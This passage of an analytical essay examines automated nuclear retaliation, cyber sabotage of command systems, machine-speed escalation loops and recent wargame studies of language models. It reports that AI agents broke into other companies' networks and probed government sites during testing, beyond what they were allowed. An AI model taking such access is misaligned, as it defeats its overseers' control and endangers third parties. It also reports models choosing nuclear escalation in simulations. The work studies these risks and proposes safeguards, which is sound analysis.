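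Automation could make the problem worse. A state that does not know its automatic system has been sabotaged will refuse to give way, and the rival that sabotaged it will treat the threat as empty. The rival may also be mistaken, because a routine software update could have removed its access without its noticing, in which case the system will fire when the rival attacks.

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when one side is much stronger, as with the United States and North Korea. The stronger state will almost certainly hack the weaker one's command system as a precaution. The weaker state may then go to the brink of war because it trusts a deterrent that no longer works. North Korea is also one of the states with the most reason to want automatic retaliation, so it might rely on the system that American hackers would try hardest to disable.

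The paper sorts crises by whether an intruder has compromised the command system, whether the victim has detected this, and whether the victim has repaired the damage. The middle column below gives the outcomes Gartzke and Lindsay predict when leaders make the decisions. The right-hand column considers the same cases with a hypothetical system that launches whenever it detects a compromise.

| Situation | Gartzke and Lindsay's prediction | With an automatic cyber trigger |
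|---|---|---|
| No compromise, nothing detected | Deterrence holds | Deterrence holds |
| Compromise, not detected | Greater risk of war, because the victim is overconfident | The same, and the trigger does not fire |
| Compromise detected but not repaired | The intruder can extract concessions, or the victim feels pressure to fire first | Launch |
| Compromise detected and repaired | Growing hostility | Launch, unless the repair comes first |
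| No compromise, but a false detection that the victim cannot clear up | The rival can bluff, or the victim feels pressure to fire first | Launch by mistake |

With an automated trigger, detecting an intrusion starts a nuclear war, whereas without one the victim can still negotiate, even if relations are worse than before. The prospect of war would probably frighten rivals who expected to be caught into staying out of the network. But Gartzke and Lindsay think that states which believe they can stay hidden will find such intrusions almost irresistible, and those states tend to have the most skilled hackers.

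Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is theoretical and partly depends on the assumption that a victim can quickly repair any flaw it finds, which they admit is not always realistic. If some hacks still work after the victim discovers them, an intruder could reveal one during a crisis to demand concessions. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this leverage to be short-lived, because the victim could go back on the bargain once it had repaired its system. It would work only on a government that still controlled its own response, since an automatic trigger would have launched as soon as it detected the hack.

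### Claiming to have the machine

In the Estonia scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has switched the system on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of this itself, and Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that it would show them the code. A state could demonstrate the system, but a convincing test of a cyber trigger would reveal something about which intrusions the trigger can detect. Enemies may also doubt that a leader would hand so much power to a computer.

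If enemies cannot check whether a government has an automatic system, the government has an incentive to bluff. Claiming to have one might deter as well as building one, without the risk of a mistaken launch. Teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame wanted to announce automatic retaliation during a crisis, when they had no time to build it.

In 1959, Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling noted that Khrushchev may not have had missiles that could reach Washington at the time. Schelling granted that the performance might have intimidated somebody, but he did not want the United States to rely on a similar ritual.

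Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state's claim to have automated its weapons need not fully convince an enemy, because even a modest suspicion that it is true could make the enemy more cautious. They expect the claim to be more believable from a government with a great deal at stake, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own military. A leader who makes the claim in public also risks his reputation, because if he is caught lying, people will be slower to believe the next such claim, even if it is true.

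A state that falsely claims to have a cyber trigger could go a long time without being caught. The obvious test is to break into its network and see whether anything happens. If nothing does, the claim may be false, or a real system may have missed the intrusion or been set to ignore one so minor. The rival would have risked nuclear war and learned very little. Yet a rival who suspects a bluff may be tempted to try, so the threat could encourage the kind of intrusion it was meant to deter.

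Bluffing also affects the government that does it. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a country in the Western hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling did not know whether Kennedy meant it, but he thought American officials probably took the statement as policy, and that saying it must have made such a response somewhat more likely. Officers who hear their leader announce automatic retaliation may likewise prepare to carry it out.

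Survey respondents reacted to a description of an automatic system, so the results support claiming to have one more than building one. A state that fears the death of its leaders still has a reason to build a real system, since a false claim provides no means of retaliating after they die. For a state that only wants to discourage hackers, a real system adds a risk of accidental launch and may not deter them any more than the claim alone.

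### How much accident risk would be worth it

Nobody knows how much deterrence automation would add, but simple arithmetic shows how safe the system would have to be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state faces a 0.1% chance of deliberate nuclear attack each year, and that an automatic system cuts this to 0.05%. If *a* is the yearly chance of accidental launch that the system adds, the total yearly risk falls only if:

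0.05% + *a* < 0.1%, so *a* < 0.05%

The system breaks even if it adds a risk of one accidental launch in 2,000 years, or 0.05% a year, assuming that an accidental launch and a deliberate attack would do equal harm. The assumption is crude, but an accidental launch at another nuclear power would kill people in a country that had not attacked, and would probably bring retaliation. If an accident were twice as harmful as a deliberate attack, the break-even risk would fall to 0.025% a year. If it were half as harmful, because the victim recognised the mistake and held back, the break-even risk would rise to 0.1% a year.

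Engineers would then have to show that the system met the limit. If the chance of an accident were exactly 0.05% a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years would be 0.9995 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% after about 6,000 years. They would therefore need about 6,000 system-years without an accident to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.05%. A system that had run perfectly since Perimeter entered service in 1985 would have about 41. Running a hundred copies for 60 years would reach 6,000, but the copies would share the same software and flaws.

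The requirement depends heavily on how well the threat deters:

| Yearly chance of attack with automation (0.1% without it) | Accident risk the system may add | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 0% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Even a system that prevented every deliberate attack would need about 3,000 years of perfect operation. The surveys give no reason to expect more than a small gain in deterrence, and a system with only a small gain would need far longer.

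Supporters could object that the system would be on only during crises. If it ran for ten days a year and still halved the yearly chance of attack, the whole 0.05% would have to fall within those ten days, and engineers would need about 60,000 days, or 164 years, without a failure. That is much less than 6,000 years, but all of those days would have to resemble a real crisis, with frightened officials, forces on alert and skilled hackers trying to break in.

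The benefit is just as hard to measure. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. If the annual chance of an attack had been 0.1%, the probability of going those 81 years without one would have been about 92%. Halving the annual chance to 0.05% would have raised that probability only to about 96%. A government could therefore run an automatic system for a lifetime without being attacked and still have almost no evidence that the system had prevented an attack.

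## What happens when both sides react at machine speed?

If a rival has also automated its response, each system's output becomes part of the other's input, and a false alarm on one side can produce real military movements on both.

### How an alarm could feed itself

In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals, A and B, each side uses software that watches its networks and can raise the readiness of its forces. A's software finds a foreign program in a relay station. B's spies planted it to check that A was not about to launch, but the software classifies it as hostile, disconnects the station and orders mobile missiles out of their bases. B loses this source of reassurance just as its satellites detect the missiles leaving. B's software treats the two events as preparation for an attack and puts bombers on alert. A's software then treats the bomber alert as confirmation that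 the intrusion was the start of an attack.

Every step after the spying is defensive. A 2020 Institute for Security and Technology paper on vulnerable command systems warns that a state that thinks its arsenal is exposed may feel compelled to protect it, and that its efforts could trigger an arms race or even an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

The error in the story is that A treats B's reaction to A's own alert as independent evidence about B. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that A begins with a 1% estimate that B is planning to attack, and assumes that each military move it observes is ten times as likely if B is planning an attack as if it is not. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by ten with every move:

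odds of an attack after *n* moves = (1 ÷ 99) × 10ⁿ

| What A observes | A's estimate if each move counts as new evidence | A's estimate if B would respond this way regardless |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion alone | 1% | 1% |
| B puts bombers on alert | 9% | 1% |
| B disperses mobile missiles | 50% | 1% |
| B sends more submarines to sea | 91% | 1% |

In the right-hand column, A knows that B answers every alert with an alert, whatever B intends, so A learns nothing from B's alerts about whether B plans to attack. A real government would usually be somewhere between the two columns. B might be using the crisis as cover, and bombers on alert can attack sooner, whatever the reason.

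Human governments can make the same mistake, and speed does not change the arithmetic. But if the three moves take a week, a diplomat has time to point out that B is only responding. If software orders all three within a minute, officers on both sides may still be reading the first alert.

A third party could also start the process. During the Cold War, some strategists feared a "catalytic" nuclear war, which a small nuclear power would deliberately provoke between the two superpowers. It never happened, but Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that such a plot is becoming more plausible in the digital era. If two automatic systems reacted to each other, the plotter would need to fool only one of them.

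### The comparison with the 2010 stock-market crash

Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, an article on automating nuclear command, recalls the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a single computer in charge of American nuclear weapons begins a simulation that nearly leads to a real launch. A runaway exchange between two such machines is often called a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the risks analysts expect from military AI. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and quickly recovered most of the loss.

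The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law attributes the crash to a conflict between trading algorithms. Each was built to exploit the market while avoiding losses. In a situation their designers had not foreseen, they rapidly passed falling securities back and forth, and human investors worsened the crash by selling too. The Center argues that if this could happen in a tightly regulated market, a flash war could also happen.

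The market recovered partly because an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Prices began to rise soon afterwards, and exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices. The comparison understates the danger in two respects, because no authority can pause two hostile states and nobody can undo a nuclear explosion.

The comparison with algorithmic trading overstates the danger in other respects. A trading algorithm can complete thousands of sales in a second, but crews need hours to disperse mobile missiles and days to send more submarines to sea. Even when forces are on high alert, somebody must order a launch. Two programs could therefore quickly raise each other's alert levels without starting a war, as long as neither has authority to fire. The people in charge would have some time to notice that no missiles were in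 the air.

These delays give much less protection against a cyber trigger. Suppose A's software responds to an intrusion by hacking back, and B's system launches when it detects an intrusion into its command network. Everything between the first alarm and the launch order happens inside computers. If B has missiles in silos, always ready to fire, it also doesn't need to move its forces before launching. The only remaining delay would be waiting for a human to give the order, and B has removed it by automating the order.

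The investors who sold in 2010 show the risk of relying on human judgement alone. They were free to wait, but they were reacting to the same falling prices as the machines. An officer whose screen shows only B's rising alert level could make the same error as A's software in the table. To avoid it, he would need to know what A's own forces had done a minute earlier.

Engineers and regulators can also study how trading algorithms interact, because they do so every working day. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the relationship between AI and stability may change as states learn more about AI systems. But two rivals that keep their systems secret cannot test them against each other. Each could test its own software against a simulated opponent, and would learn how the real one behaved only in a crisis.

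### Autonomous weapons and language models in wargames

In an early attempt to test the argument, RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to explore a conventional conflict between forces equipped with AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is useful evidence about the risks of fast weapons, but the game was exploratory, did not test an automatic nuclear response, and predates the present generation of AI. The researchers recommended playing more scenarios at both the operational and strategic levels.

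More recent experiments have replaced national leaders with large language models, which are AI systems trained mainly on text. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each of 329 turns, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

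| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both seats when it played a copy of itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In both of its cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme nuclear option, and the simulation replaced that choice with all-out war.

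The replacement followed a rule meant to represent accidents. With a small probability, the simulation substituted a more escalatory action for the one a model had chosen, and told only that model. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the accidents always escalated the conflict and happened only after a game had reached nuclear levels. That is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often wars would occur, but the rule is still a reasonable way to study how an opponent responds to unintended escalation.

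Payne could observe the opponent's next move after 268 nuclear-level actions. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and only 18% of the time once tactical nuclear weapons were in use. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

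A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gives a much calmer picture. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Each question asked for a single multiple-choice decision. The researchers varied the country making the decision and, in some versions, added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Every model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

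In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons often in Payne's games but seldom in the benchmark, so the design of the exercise must account for much of the gap. Payne's models played against an opponent over many turns and could lose, while those in the benchmark answered one question and were not told what happened next.

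The answers were also inconsistent. When the same escalation question was run five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because a sensible strategy may differ between countries. They had no human answers for comparison, and the models could not ask for more information, which a careful adviser might do first.

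League and Dawson (2026) found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that a game's objective can matter a great deal. In their first two versions of a border crisis, AI players set their own aims, described their moves freely and found ways to avoid war. In the third, the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have separated the effect of the goal from other differences between their game and Payne's.

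Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the text they are trained on. That text is full of threats and resolve and contains much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. It may be compatible with League and Dawson's result, because a goal of winning could draw out patterns that a model would otherwise seldom use.

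None of this is good evidence about a purpose-built launch system. Such a system would not need a language model and would have no reputation to protect or territory to win. Engineers could make it always give the same output for the same input, which would remove the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found. But a consistent system could still be part of a feedback loop if its rule treated the rival's precautions as signs of attack.

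The studies are more relevant to decision support, but even there they show only how specific model versions behave in artificial conditions. League and Dawson describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This is a good reason for caution, because a model that is repeating history may look as if it is assessing the current crisis.

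### Intruders without orders, and leaders in a hurry

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites. There is no public evidence that any of these agents reached a nuclear command system. But the incidents show that a skilled intrusion can happen without any state intending it, and the loop between A and B started with the assumption that a state had intended the intrusion.

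Several specialists think the nuclear danger from AI still lies mainly with people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if models were included in the decision chain or gained unauthorised access to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses similar confidence about the near future.

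AI can still influence the decision when people remain in charge. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could contribute to nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up spirals of escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. In an earlier book chapter, Slovic and Lin (2020) wrote that fast, intuitive reactions serve people well in most of life but may be the worst way to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

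A recent case shows how an AI error can lead to military preparations even when people are involved at every stage. In the spring of 2026, according to a CNN report that Biddle describes, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. It wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle claims that this almost started a war, but that is hard to verify because nobody can know how China would have responded to an interception.

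### Breaking the loop

A useful delay would apply to moving nuclear forces but not to defending a network. Software could isolate an infected computer at once, because waiting might let the intruder do more damage. A person would have to approve any change in nuclear readiness, after a fixed pause and with a record of what both sides had done so far. An hour might be enough to check the missile-warning sensors and ask whether the other side was only reacting. The pause would not need to last until investigators had identified the intruder, which could take weeks.

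One state can break the loop without the other's agreement. If B leaves its bombers on the ground when A's missiles move, A receives no further evidence of an attack, and its estimate stays at 1%. This is risky for B because A might really be preparing to strike. B could accept that risk more easily if its nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

A could use a hotline to explain to B that it had found a foreign program, disconnected a relay station and dispersed its missile launchers as a precaution. B's leaders could confirm part of this if their spies told them they had planted the program. A call would help less if neither government knew where the program came from, but each could still promise to hold its forces in place while both investigated. The people answering the line would need authority to pause the alert. The American and Chinese governments could give that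 authority to the staff of their new channel for AI incidents.

Rivals could also agree beforehand which precautions they would take after a cyberattack, so that neither mistook them for preparations to launch. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes that all nuclear-armed states renew talks on the role of AI and adopt the American and Chinese commitment to keep it out of launch decisions. To prevent this kind of loop, they would have to extend the commitment to decisions about alert levels. Otherwise two governments could keep the commitment while their software raised both arsenals to the highest alert level.
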